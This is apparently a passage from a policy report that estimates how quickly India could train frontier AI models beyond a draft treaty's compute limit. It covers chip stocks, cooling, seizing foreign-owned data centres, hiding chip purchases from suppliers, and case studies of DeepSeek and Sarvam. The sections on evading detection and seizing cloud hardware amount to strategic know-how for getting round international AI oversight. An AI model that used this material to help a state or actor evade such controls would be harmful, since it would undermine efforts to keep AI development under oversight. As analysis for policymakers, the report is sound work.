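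The cooling a site needs depends on which chips the state buys. A server with eight H100s uses about 10 kilowatts and can be cooled with air, so engineers can spread 400 of these servers, enough for target B, through an ordinary data centre. Nvidia's newest systems use over 120 kilowatts per cabinet and need liquid cooling, which most older Indian data centres lack. A target C site that used evaporative cooling, at a typical 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, would need about 15 million litres a day, which would be a serious problem in a dry inland region but manageable on the coast.

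Money mainly limits the current programme. The IndiaAI Mission received 1,000 crore rupees (about $106 million) for 2026–27, which would buy only 2,500 H100-equivalents at Yotta's price even if the mission spent it all on chips. A government that had decided on a breakout could find far more. India could afford the hardware for target C, which would cost about $14 billion, or a sixth of its annual defence budget, but it could not easily hide spending on that scale.

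### Using foreign-owned data centres at home

The Indian government could rent computing time from Google or Microsoft in India, as any customer can. This would be as quick as renting abroad, and the company could cut off access just as easily. But because the chips would be in India, the government might be able to seize them.

After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia kept over 400 airliners that belonged to foreign leasing companies. Russian airlines continued to fly most of them for years, using spare parts from other planes and from third countries. So a state can seize complicated machines and keep using them even when their makers have stopped helping.

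A seized cloud data centre would be harder to use than a seized airliner. The owner could lock the machines from abroad within minutes of learning about the seizure, and engineers would then have to wipe thousands of servers and rebuild the network's software. Google's sites would be especially difficult because many of their accelerators are Google's own TPUs, which few people outside the company know how to run without its systems. The work might take a few months with Nvidia chips, but there is no good precedent for estimating how long it would take with TPUs.

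American export rules could make India more dependent on these sites. If the United States added India to the list of five countries, Indian companies would need licences to import chips, but Google and Microsoft could keep importing them under the exemption. India's stock of chips would keep growing, but its government could readily use a smaller share of it.

### Making chips at home

India had approved ten chip projects by August 2025, and none will make frontier accelerators. Most will package and test chips made elsewhere. Micron's plant at Sanand does this for memory chips, and Tata's plant in Assam does it for chips used in cars and phones. An HCL-Foxconn joint venture will make display driver chips, and SiCSem, in Odisha, will make silicon carbide devices for power equipment.

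The most advanced is Tata's factory at Dholera, a partnership with the Taiwanese company Powerchip. It will print circuits at 28 nanometres and larger, a technology that was new in about 2011, and planned to make its first chips around the end of 2026. Nvidia's H100 comes from a 4-nanometre process at TSMC, also in Taiwan, several generations ahead. (The nanometre figures are now mostly marketing names, but a smaller number still means a faster and more efficient chip.)

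A factory like Dholera could in theory make a less powerful accelerator. Google's first TPU, a 28-nanometre chip from 2015, performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so about 21 of them equal one H100 at this arithmetic. Matching the 3,250 H100s for target B would take 70,000 of these TPUs. Dholera could produce that many in a day at its planned output of 50,000 wafers a month.

The first TPU could only run models that were already trained, so India would have to design a version that can train them, which usually takes two or three years. It would then have to write the software and connect 70,000 slow chips into one machine. India would also need fast memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the best kind in quantity. Dholera will need years to reach full output. Five years is an optimistic estimate for this route, while imports could supply the same compute in six months.

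Catching up with TSMC would take far longer. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, has spoken of making 7-nanometre chips by 2030. Even that process would be less advanced than the one used for the H100 in 2022. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government already refuses to let it sell them to China.

India has faced a smaller version of this problem before. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell it the most powerful Cray supercomputer it wanted, so the government set up a centre to build its own, and the first PARAM 8000 was working by 1991. Its processors came from Inmos, a British company, but Indians remember the machine, with some justification, as a triumph over an embargo.

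### Open trade, a rush and denial

India's chance of getting the chips it orders depends heavily on who knows about the breakout when it places the order. Under open trade, the government has not yet decided to attempt a breakout, and Indian companies buy what they can afford and announce it publicly. During a rush, the government has decided but its suppliers do not know. The third period, denial, begins when they find out.

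In a rush, the number of chips a state ends up with depends on how long its suppliers remain unaware:

*S* = *S*₀ + *r* × max(0, *D* − *q*)

Here *S*₀ is the stock of chips on the day of the decision, *r* is the number of chips that arrive each month once deliveries begin, *q* is the wait for the first delivery, and *D* is the detection time. Shipments are assumed to stop as soon as other states know. Yotta's order of 48,000 H100-equivalents over six months suggests an *r* of about 8,000. The table uses that rate, a *q* of three months, and India's 20,000 installed chips as *S*₀.

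| Detection time | H100-equivalents delivered in the rush | Total stock |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 20,000 |
| 6 months | 24,000 | 44,000 |
| 12 months | 72,000 | 92,000 |

If suppliers find out within three months, the rush adds no compute, however much the government spends. Even if they take a year to find out, India would not have enough for target C, which needs about 108,000 H100-equivalents for a nine-month run. If Yotta's cluster is working before the decision, it raises *S*₀ to 68,000, more than India would have after a six-month rush without the cluster.

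A richer or bolder government could order chips faster. At ten times the rate, India would have 108,000 H100-equivalents in just over four months, but it would spend over $3 billion a month and need prepared buildings with 120 megawatts of power for the chips. An order of that size would shorten *D*. Suppliers are also watching more closely than they used to. Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to track the location of their chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* (2026).

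A small rush to buy chips is much easier to hide than a large one. An order for 3,000 more H100s would look like ordinary business in a country whose government wants to add 10,000 GPUs in its next round. But it would be of little use, because India already has enough compute for target B, and people would notice purchases large enough to make a real difference.

A large chip purchase attracts the least suspicion when it is made openly, years in advance, for ordinary commercial reasons. Reliance can order 100,000 H100-equivalents for its Jamnagar data center without alarming anyone, and the chips could later be used for a breakout that nobody in India was planning when they were ordered.

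Denial has little effect on chips that have already arrived. During Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run on 16,384 H100s, faults in the GPUs and their memory caused 220 interruptions. If every interruption had destroyed a chip, which certainly overstates the losses, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of its chips in a year. At that rate, India's 20,000 installed H100-equivalents would fall to about 16,600 after two years without spare parts, still five times what target B needs. Smuggling could add some chips after a cut-off, as it has for China, but at a higher price and with a constant risk of exposure.

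A stockpile of older chips would still be useful for a breakout from a working agreement, because the target would be fixed. An H100 performs as many operations in 2028 as it did on the day it arrived, and better training methods let it achieve more with them. Chips from 2024 are already slow compared with the newest ones, but that is a problem mainly for a company that has to compete with OpenAI, which would be foolish to rely on them.

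## Judging how far skill makes up for missing compute

A skilled team can build a model with several times less computation. That is not enough for India to match the leading laboratories, since OpenAI alone has about 85 times as much computing power as the IndiaAI Mission's providers have probably installed. India already has enough chips for target B (matching the best open-weight models). Skill matters there because an unskilled team could waste months of chip time on failed runs.

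### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as a farm with few labourers can get by with more machinery. They are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, as when a haulier with ten lorries gains little from hiring a hundred drivers.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Inputs with a σ above 1 are substitutes and those with a σ below 1 are complements. At zero, output depends only on whichever input is scarcer. A common formula for research output is

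*F* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where *K* is research compute and *L* is the number of researchers, both as multiples of what the leader has. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*, and at σ = 0 it becomes the smaller of the two.) The equal weights are an assumption to keep the example simple. The table shows the output of a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips.

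| σ | Output with as many researchers as the leader | Output with ten times as many | Researchers needed to match the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 354% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 100% | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 18% | 20% | No number is enough |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | No number is enough |

So the value of a large headcount depends almost entirely on σ. India also has fewer AI researchers than the United States, so at best it could outnumber a single company. Extra people also duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this as a "stepping-on-toes" effect, by which doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

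### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could improve themselves quickly without more chips, but σ also matters for a state with people but few chips.

If pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will raise its compute per employee by σ per cent. To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu compared compute per employee with the ratio of pay to compute prices across companies and years. They got 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes.

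They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments, each about the size of the laboratory's largest model, that its research compute could run. With this measure, σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

Both results come from the same history. Computation became much cheaper relative to pay, and the laboratories spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when a cheaper input is a good substitute for labor. But their largest models grew so fast that the price of one experiment at that scale rose faster than pay. Measured by the price of such an experiment, computation became more expensive relative to pay and the laboratories still spent a growing share on it, as buyers do when they can't manage without something.

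Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption gives every company the same number of frontier-sized experiments in every year, which is a problem for an estimate of how companies adjusted that number. The higher estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when they used a different method.

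All four companies also had plenty of chips by Indian standards, so a formula fitted to them can give absurd results for developers with very few. With σ at 2.58 and the equal weights used above, the formula implies that a follower with no chips would match the leader's output if it had 3.1 times as many researchers.

The experiments version still helps in thinking about a breakout, because it shows why the answer depends on the target. At 40 per cent of peak speed, India's 20,000 installed H100-equivalents perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. That is enough for 25 runs the size of target B, so a team could test ideas at full scale and discard most of them. It is only a quarter of the compute needed for one run at target C (a match for the leading laboratories).

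Researchers can test some ideas at less than full scale. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a laboratory that can predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size, so it can run a thousand tests with the compute of one full-scale test. Choosing and interpreting small experiments well is probably one of the main ways good researchers save compute. But they still need the chips for the final run.

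### Catching up by diffusion

A follower also learns from the leader's published work, released models and former staff, which together make up diffusion. In Gan's model of November 2026, a follower's speed once the leader has halted is roughly

speed = *a* + δ × *G*

where *a* is the follower's own research, which needs compute, *G* is the remaining gap in capability, and δ is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month. In the full model, *a* also grows as the follower gets more compute and better AI systems to help with research.

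In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind the leader gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion. When the leader halts, this follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less left to copy and must rely increasingly on its own research. A follower equally far behind but with the leader's compute would catch up in 4.4 months without diffusion. It would take less than six months because computing capacity keeps growing, so it would make the same progress with more compute than the leader had.

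At the other extreme is a state with no research of its own. If diffusion closes the gap at Gan's rate of 10.6 per cent a month, the remaining gap after *t* months is

*G*(*t*) = *G*(0) × e^(−0.106*t*)

The gap halves every 6.5 months, so 28 per cent of it is left after a year and 8 per cent after two years. A state that relies entirely on copying can therefore get close to a leader that has stopped advancing quite quickly, but it never fully catches up.

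States with a little research of their own fall between these cases. With *a* held constant, the time to catch up is

*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*(0)/*a*) / δ

The logarithm weakens the effect of compute. In Gan's calibration, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a follower with a hundredth of the compute does a tenth of the research. In this simpler formula, that cut lengthens the 12 months to about 28. Doubling δ instead, perhaps by hiring people skilled at reproducing other laboratories' work, shortens the 12 months to about eight.

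Gan's calibration is illustrative, and Gan did not make it for India. The two cases look similar because Gan calculates that the follower's own research equals what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would produce, and India's installed chips come to 1.2 per cent of OpenAI's. But the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan worked out the diffusion share from those two judgements. In the simpler formula, a lag of four months would put that share at 94 per cent, and a lag of eight months would put it at 58 per cent. The scenario also begins when AI systems can already automate machine-learning engineering, and its follower keeps getting more chips, which India could not do under an embargo.

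The model has a more basic limitation for a state like India, because its follower gains capability through diffusion without using any chips. A team that has learned exactly how OpenAI trained its best model still needs chips to do the training. India's installed chips would need four years for target C's final run and two weeks for target B's, so Gan's model, in which a follower is limited mainly by what it knows, fits target B much better.

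### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the usual example of skill overcoming a shortage of chips. Its technical report says it trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in a little under two months. That took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links by writing their own communication software. They also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit form and chose a design that uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. V3 matched or beat the largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier, on most tests, and DeepSeek trained it with about an eleventh of the roughly 31 million GPU-hours Meta had used. On past trends, better methods would have cut the compute needed by a factor of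 about 1.6 over those five months anyway, which leaves a factor of about seven attributable to DeepSeek's skill.

Seven is probably too high, because Meta chose a simple design that used every parameter for every token. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older and cost about as much as the usual fall in training costs would predict. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls on China, but his comparison with the best American methods is fairer than the comparison with Meta's.

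Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions. A state can evidently train most of such a team itself. This is encouraging for India, although China's universities and AI companies gave DeepSeek a much deeper pool of talent to hire from than India has.

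DeepSeek's history is much weaker evidence that engineers can do without chips. The hedge fund behind it had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s by 2021, equivalent to about 3,200 H100s, and outside estimates of DeepSeek's later stock reach tens of thousands of chips. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that the $5.6 million covers only the model's final training, not earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

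In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips, but the companies went on to buy far more. DeepSeek has stayed among the best developers of open-weight models, but it has not overtaken the leading American laboratories.

To reach target C in a nine-month run on India's installed chips, a team would have to cut the computation by a factor of 5.4. DeepSeek may have made a cut that large relative to Meta in 2024, but an Indian team would have to make it relative to OpenAI in 2026. On past trends, the whole field takes about 18 months to make that much progress. Much of that progress comes from laboratories with a lot of compute for experiments, so a state could not count on the trend continuing if an agreement stopped their work.

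### Sarvam

Sarvam gives more direct evidence about India. In April 2025 the government chose it from 67 applicants as the first start-up to receive support for building a large model, and granted it 4,096 H100s for six months, according to Indian Startup News. Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam AI to Build India’s First Homegrown GenAI Platform in Six Months* reports that the minister promised a 70-billion-parameter model that could compete with some of the world's best.

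Sarvam launched two models on 18 February 2026, nearly ten months later, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says that it trained them from scratch in India, on 16 trillion and 12 trillion tokens. The smaller model uses 2.4 billion parameters for each token and the larger about 10 billion, so the main training runs took roughly

30B: 6 × 2.4 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP

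105B: 6 × 10 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

India's best-known home-grown model probably used too little training compute to exceed the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP, although its developer, Sarvam, would have needed approval for the run. Target B is about 14 times larger.

At 40 per cent of peak speed, 4,096 H100s could do both runs in about a week, yet Sarvam had them for six months. The length of the grant does not measure training time, and the chips may have arrived in stages or run well below that speed. Sarvam also had to run experiments, generate artificial training text and do reinforcement learning. Still, the grant provided for about 25 times the computation of the final runs. If a new team needed that much for target B, it would take all of India's installed chips about a year. That estimate is high, but more realistic than the two weeks for the final run alone.

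The state appears to have paid for nearly all of this compute. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) values the support at 246.72 crore rupees, or about $26 million. That works out to 138 rupees for each of the grant's 17.9 million GPU-hours, close to the full rate for an H100.

The table compares the larger model with three models of similar size from the second half of 2025 and with the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, which is much larger. All scores are percentages from Sarvam AI.

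| Test | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 | 81.0 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench v6) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 | 57.6 |

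Sarvam had caught up with good small models from about six months earlier, and it came within a few points of R1 on most of these tests with roughly a quarter of the training computation. This was a respectable result for a first attempt at this scale. Sarvam was much further behind the best models available at the time, especially on practical work. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released three weeks earlier, scored about 77 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Sarvam AI says that other laboratories train their newest models with much larger clusters and budgets.

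Sarvam's founders say in Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026) that only 30 to 40 people work on its models, with a core group of about 15. So India can already assemble a large enough team for target A (a model just over the draft treaty's limit), and Sarvam's team has finished a training run only slightly below that limit.

Sarvam also had a lot of help from abroad, which makes it a good example of diffusion. Nvidia's page about the project lists Nvidia's network equipment, training software and Nemotron datasets among the things Sarvam used, and Nvidia's engineers worked with Sarvam to make the finished models run faster. Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, claimed in Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026) that the company had built everything with "no data dependency", but that fits poorly with its use of the Nemotron datasets. Sarvam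 AI also says that it took some of its training prompts from open datasets and filtered them with other developers' open models. There is nothing wrong with using such help, but a team cut off from Nvidia would have to do without its engineers.

These models don't show whether Sarvam could handle a run for target B. Its co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, told Business Today that India still falls short in running imported systems efficiently at scale. Jaspreet Bindra, founder of the firm AI & Beyond, praised the work but said that "sometimes we take too much pride in frugality."

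Sarvam's next model should be a better test. *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* (Kanchwala) describes a plan to build a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Sarvam still intended to launch it "soon". If it resembles Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, training it would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or three weeks on 4,096 H100s. India might then reach target A through an ordinary commercial project.

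Few Indians outside such companies get to practise training at scale. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where Is Its AI Industry?*, cite an analysis of IndiaAI's compute subsidies up to October 2026, which found that builders of large models had received 83 per cent of the money. Researchers, students and fellows had received 0.8 per cent, or about 101 million rupees. That would pay for about 80 H100s for a year if the state covered the full price, or about 200 if it covered 40 per cent. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan object that this split starves the wider industry. Concentrating the money helps a breakout by giving a few teams experience with large clusters, but most of the 50,460 people in India's headcount will learn nothing from it about training at scale.

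### Selling Chinese models

In November 2026 Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs AI models for paying customers on chips in India. It offers Sarvam's own model alongside open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) reports that many Indians were angry at the company most associated with AI independence for selling Chinese models. On the day the service opened, Raghavan warned a conference in Bengaluru that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony", according to Business Standard.

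The government denied that Sarvam had misused public support, and Sarvam said its service offering Chinese models runs on GPUs bought with private money, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. Offering those models makes commercial sense because customers want the best model they can get, but Sarvam would have less reason to do so if its own were as good.

Token Factory gives Indian engineers practice in serving very large models on local chips, but it does not by itself bring India closer to target B, because India did not train these models. The models can also help a team train its own model by writing practice problems, grading answers and generating training text. Sarvam already uses open models for some of this work, and it can continue without the Chinese developers' permission because it has the parameters on its own machines.

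### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now write much of the leading laboratories' code and do a growing share of their research. Whitfill and Wu note that as early as 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. Such systems could make India's large number of engineers much less of an advantage.

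Whitfill and Wu's model shows how. Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, the research workforce becomes

*L* = *H* + *A* × *K* / *c*

where *H* is the number of human researchers, *K* is the compute set aside for running AI researchers, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *c* is the compute that one AI researcher needs. Suppose that one H100 can run one AI researcher as good as a person with a doctorate, and that India and OpenAI each use a tenth of their chips this way. India would add 2,000 researchers to its 9,300 people with doctorates, and OpenAI would add 170,000 to its staff. The assumption of one chip per researcher is arbitrary, but OpenAI would get 85 times as many AI researchers as India whatever the figure. On this view, chips buy both the experiments and the people to run them, and a state that has only people loses on both counts.

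People would keep some of their value as long as AI systems could not do all of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour among the possible bottlenecks, along with compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better AI shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do, but the tasks are complements, so the remaining ones can limit overall progress. That would make a few people with excellent judgement more valuable, but it would do little for tens of thousands of competent engineers, whose work AI systems would probably take over first.

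The opposing view is that India lacks experience as well as chips, and that AI agents can supply some of it. India may have only about 50 people with frontier experience, and few of its engineers have run a large cluster. An agent that can write the software for a training run, read the error logs and suggest why one chip keeps failing gives a new team some of that experience for the price of a subscription. The same agent could also help a state with far fewer engineers than India, so good agents would erode India's advantage over other states that are short of chips.

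Both views are plausible, and they apply to different targets. For target B, India has enough chips but too few experienced people, so good agents should shorten a breakout. They would be most useful for avoiding the failed runs and badly planned experiments that can make a first attempt cost many times as much as its final run. For target C, India has far too few chips, and an agent that saves a team three months of debugging doesn't help much when the final run takes four years.

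The optimistic view is weak on access, because American companies control the best systems. They can see what a customer asks and close the account, or their government can tell them to. OpenAI blocked developers in China from using its models in 2024. A breakout team that sent its training code to an American company's servers every day would also reveal its secret. Indian officials already worry about this kind of dependence. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that the government may ask the defence and aerospace industries to avoid foreign companies' frontier models.

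Open-weight models are much harder to take away. In mid-2026 the best of them were nearly as capable as the best closed model. Anyone who has downloaded one can keep it, so Sarvam could go on using the ones it already runs even if China's laboratories stopped releasing new models. A trillion-parameter model stored in 8-bit form needs about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on two servers with eight H100s each. Twenty pairs of these servers would use 320 chips, less than 2 per cent of India's installed stock, and could run several agents for every member of a 150-person team.

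## A worked estimate of India's breakout time

With its current chips, India would probably need about two months to train a model just over the draft treaty's limit (target A) and about a year to match the best open-weight models (target B). To match the leading laboratories (target C), it would need more than six years for the final training run alone. The estimate for target B could easily be wrong by a factor of two, mainly because nobody knows how much chip time a new team would spend on experiments and failed runs.

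### The formula

A government can gather chips and recruit a team at the same time, so only the slower of the two holds it up:

breakout time = max(*chips*, *team*) + *training* + *other work*

Each term is a length of time. "Other work" covers experiments, failed runs and tuning after the final run. The sum slightly overstates the total time, because some experiments can start before the whole team has arrived.

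Training time is a division:

*training* = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues use the same relation in reverse to estimate the size of finished runs.

### Training time

The base case uses the 12,896 H100s from the IndiaAI Mission's first round of bidding. A training run works best on identical chips, and this is the largest set of identical fast chips that India is known to have. At 40 per cent of peak speed, with 86,400 seconds in a day, they perform

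12,896 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day

| Size of the final run | On 12,896 H100s | On 4,096 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (target A) | 2.3 days | 7 days |
| 10^25 FLOP (target B) | 23 days | 71 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7.5 months | 2 years |
| 10^27 FLOP (target C) | 6 years | 20 years |

The times for 12,896 chips are lower bounds, because the chips belong to several providers and sit in different buildings. The largest block that one Indian team is known to have used is Sarvam's 4,096. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, across more than one cluster. But those companies had excellent networks and a lot of practice, so an Indian team would be unwise to try this on a first attempt.

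Forty per cent of peak may also be too generous. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs, but India's own record is uneven. TelecomTalk's *Sarvam AI Launches Sarvam-1, New Language Model Optimised for Indian Languages* reports that Sarvam trained an earlier 2-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens using 1,024 GPUs for five days. If those were H100s, the run achieved about 5 per cent of their peak speed, or 11 per cent if the model was also trained on an equal amount of English text and code. Both figures are far below 40 per cent, though small models use large clusters inefficiently, so they probably understate what a run for target B would achieve.

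Nvidia's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* reports that Sarvam's early clusters were unreliable during month-long runs, and that its GPUs often sat idle while slower processors prepared the training text. Nvidia says Sarvam later scaled almost perfectly to more than 4,096 H100s, though the company was selling the equipment. Good scaling means that adding chips speeds up the work in proportion, but it doesn't show what share of its peak speed each chip reached.

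### Recruiting, experiments and failed runs

The *chips* term is small for targets A and B because most of India's public GPUs are idle, and a government could probably take over the ones it wanted within a month.

Recruiting takes longer. The electronics ministry called for proposals to build large models ten days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and chose Sarvam in April, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. Choosing a team that already existed therefore took the state about three months. For target B, it would have to assemble around 150 technical staff, perhaps 15 of them with frontier experience. A reasonable middle guess for this is four months, with a fair range of two to eight.

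The best evidence on other work comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which compares three companies' spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models they released.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
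| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

By these figures, a developer spends between 3.4 and 9.4 times as much on everything else as on its final runs. Denain and Wu warn that they measured spending, not operations, and that chips sit idle more often during experiments. Spending suits a breakout estimate better, because spending on rented chips tracks the hours they are occupied, and those hours delay a state with a fixed number of chips.

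A follower should need fewer experiments, because the leaders have already found out what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's share also falls to 12.2 per cent if its video models are excluded, although that figure is too low because the total still includes research on them. The data cover only three companies and have wide error margins, so it would be rash to assume that copying the leaders would greatly reduce the number of experiments India needs. The estimate for target B uses Z.ai's share, the middle of the three.

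A team could skip most of the experiments by following an open recipe, such as the one in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The paper presents six models whose developers released the training data, code, logs, intermediate versions and final parameters. The largest uses 23 billion parameters for each token, and ranks first or second on most tests of coding and agent work against four open-weight models from about the same time. If it was trained on 10 trillion tokens, repeating its main training run would take about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to reach target A.

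### The calculation for target B

The final run would take 71 days, or 2.3 months, on a single block of 4,096 H100s. The other work can use all 12,896, since most experiments are small enough to fit in one provider's building. At Z.ai's share it needs 7.1 times the chip time of the final run:

7.1 × 23 days ≈ 160 days, or 5.3 months

The middle estimate is therefore

max(1, 4) + 2.3 + 5.3 ≈ 12 months

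The final run and other work together take about 57 million GPU-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume, renting that much would cost $86 million to $171 million. That is close to what MiniMax and Z.ai, which both make good open-weight models, each spent in a year, so the estimate is about right.

Sarvam's progress suggests that a year is, if anything, optimistic. Kanchwala reports that at the end of July 2026 the company expected to release its trillion-parameter model within six months, which would be almost a year after it launched its 105-billion-parameter one. If the new model resembles Kimi K2, its final run will be about a third the size of target B's. A government could give a team more chips than Sarvam has, and the team wouldn't have customers to serve, but it would still have to move faster than India's best AI company has so far.

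### Results for the three targets

The estimate also depends on when other states cut off the supply of chips. In the table, the open-trade column assumes that Yotta's planned cluster and the first part of Reliance's site are already running when the government decides. The other two columns start from India's present chips and assume that denial begins on the day of the decision. Each cell gives a range and the input that affects it most.

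| Target | Open trade | Rush | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: just over the draft treaty's limit | 1 to 10 months; whether an existing team does the work | The same | The same |
| B: the best open-weight models | 4 to 12 months; recruiting | 6 to 20 months; detection time | 7 to 20 months; experiments and failed runs |
| C: the leading laboratories | 3 to 6 years; chips for experiments | At least 5 years at Yotta's rate of buying; detection time | Over 6 years for the final run alone; number of chips |

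Target A needs no imports, so the supply conditions don't affect it. Two months is enough if Sarvam's engineers do the work, since they already have the software and data. The upper figure is ten months, which is how long Sarvam took from its selection to its launch.

For target B, the low end under denial assumes two months of recruiting and MiniMax's share of final runs. The high end assumes eight months, OpenAI's share, and chips that reach only 30 per cent of peak speed. A rush that went unnoticed for six months would shorten the middle estimate from 12 months to about eight, and buying openly beforehand would shorten it to about seven. Even with Yotta's cluster, the team would need several months to recruit people and interpret their experiments.

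Reaching target C under open trade would require India to commit nearly all of its chips. The final run would take nearly nine months on Reliance's first 120 megawatts. The other work would then occupy every large Indian cluster for another year and a half if India split its compute between the final run and other work as MiniMax did, or for more than four years if it split it as OpenAI did. A rush to buy chips at ten times Yotta's rate would shorten the time to target C to a little over two and a half years if it stayed secret for six months, which is unlikely for purchases that large.

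Under denial, nobody would simply start a six-year run. Epoch AI thinks that runs much longer than a year are unlikely under present conditions, and a sensible government would wait for better methods first. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year. If India waits *w* years before starting, the final run ends after

*w* + 6.2 ÷ 3^*w* years

The total time is shortest, at 2.7 years, when India waits about 21 months and then trains for 11. If methods improve half as fast, the shortest total is about four years. Both estimates leave out the experiments and assume that all 12,896 chips can work together. They also assume that methods keep improving, which an agreement might prevent.

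### Which input changes the answer most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the middle estimate for target B under denial. It assumes that doubling the number of available people with frontier experience halves recruiting time. The starting number is 60, the middle figure after correcting for emigration. For target C, the table shows only the final run on the base-case chips.

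| Change | Target B | Target C, final run only |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 months | 6.2 years |
| Twice as many chips | 8 months | 3.1 years |
| Diaspora returns (105 experienced people) | 10 months | 6.2 years |
| Skilled team halved (30 experienced people) | 16 months | 6.2 years |
| Half the share of peak speed | 19 months | 12.4 years |
| Final runs take MiniMax's share of chip time | 9 months | 6.2 years |
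| Final runs take Sarvam's share (about 4%) | 24 months | 6.2 years |

For target C, only chips and the speed they reach make any difference.

For target B, doubling the chips shortens the estimate by about as much as halving the skilled team lengthens it. The estimate changes most with the amount of chip time spent outside the final run. If that were proportionally as high as Sarvam's grant allowed, target B would take two years. The rows about people understate the effect of skill because they count only slower or faster recruiting. A team with half as many experienced members would probably also waste more runs and get less out of each chip.

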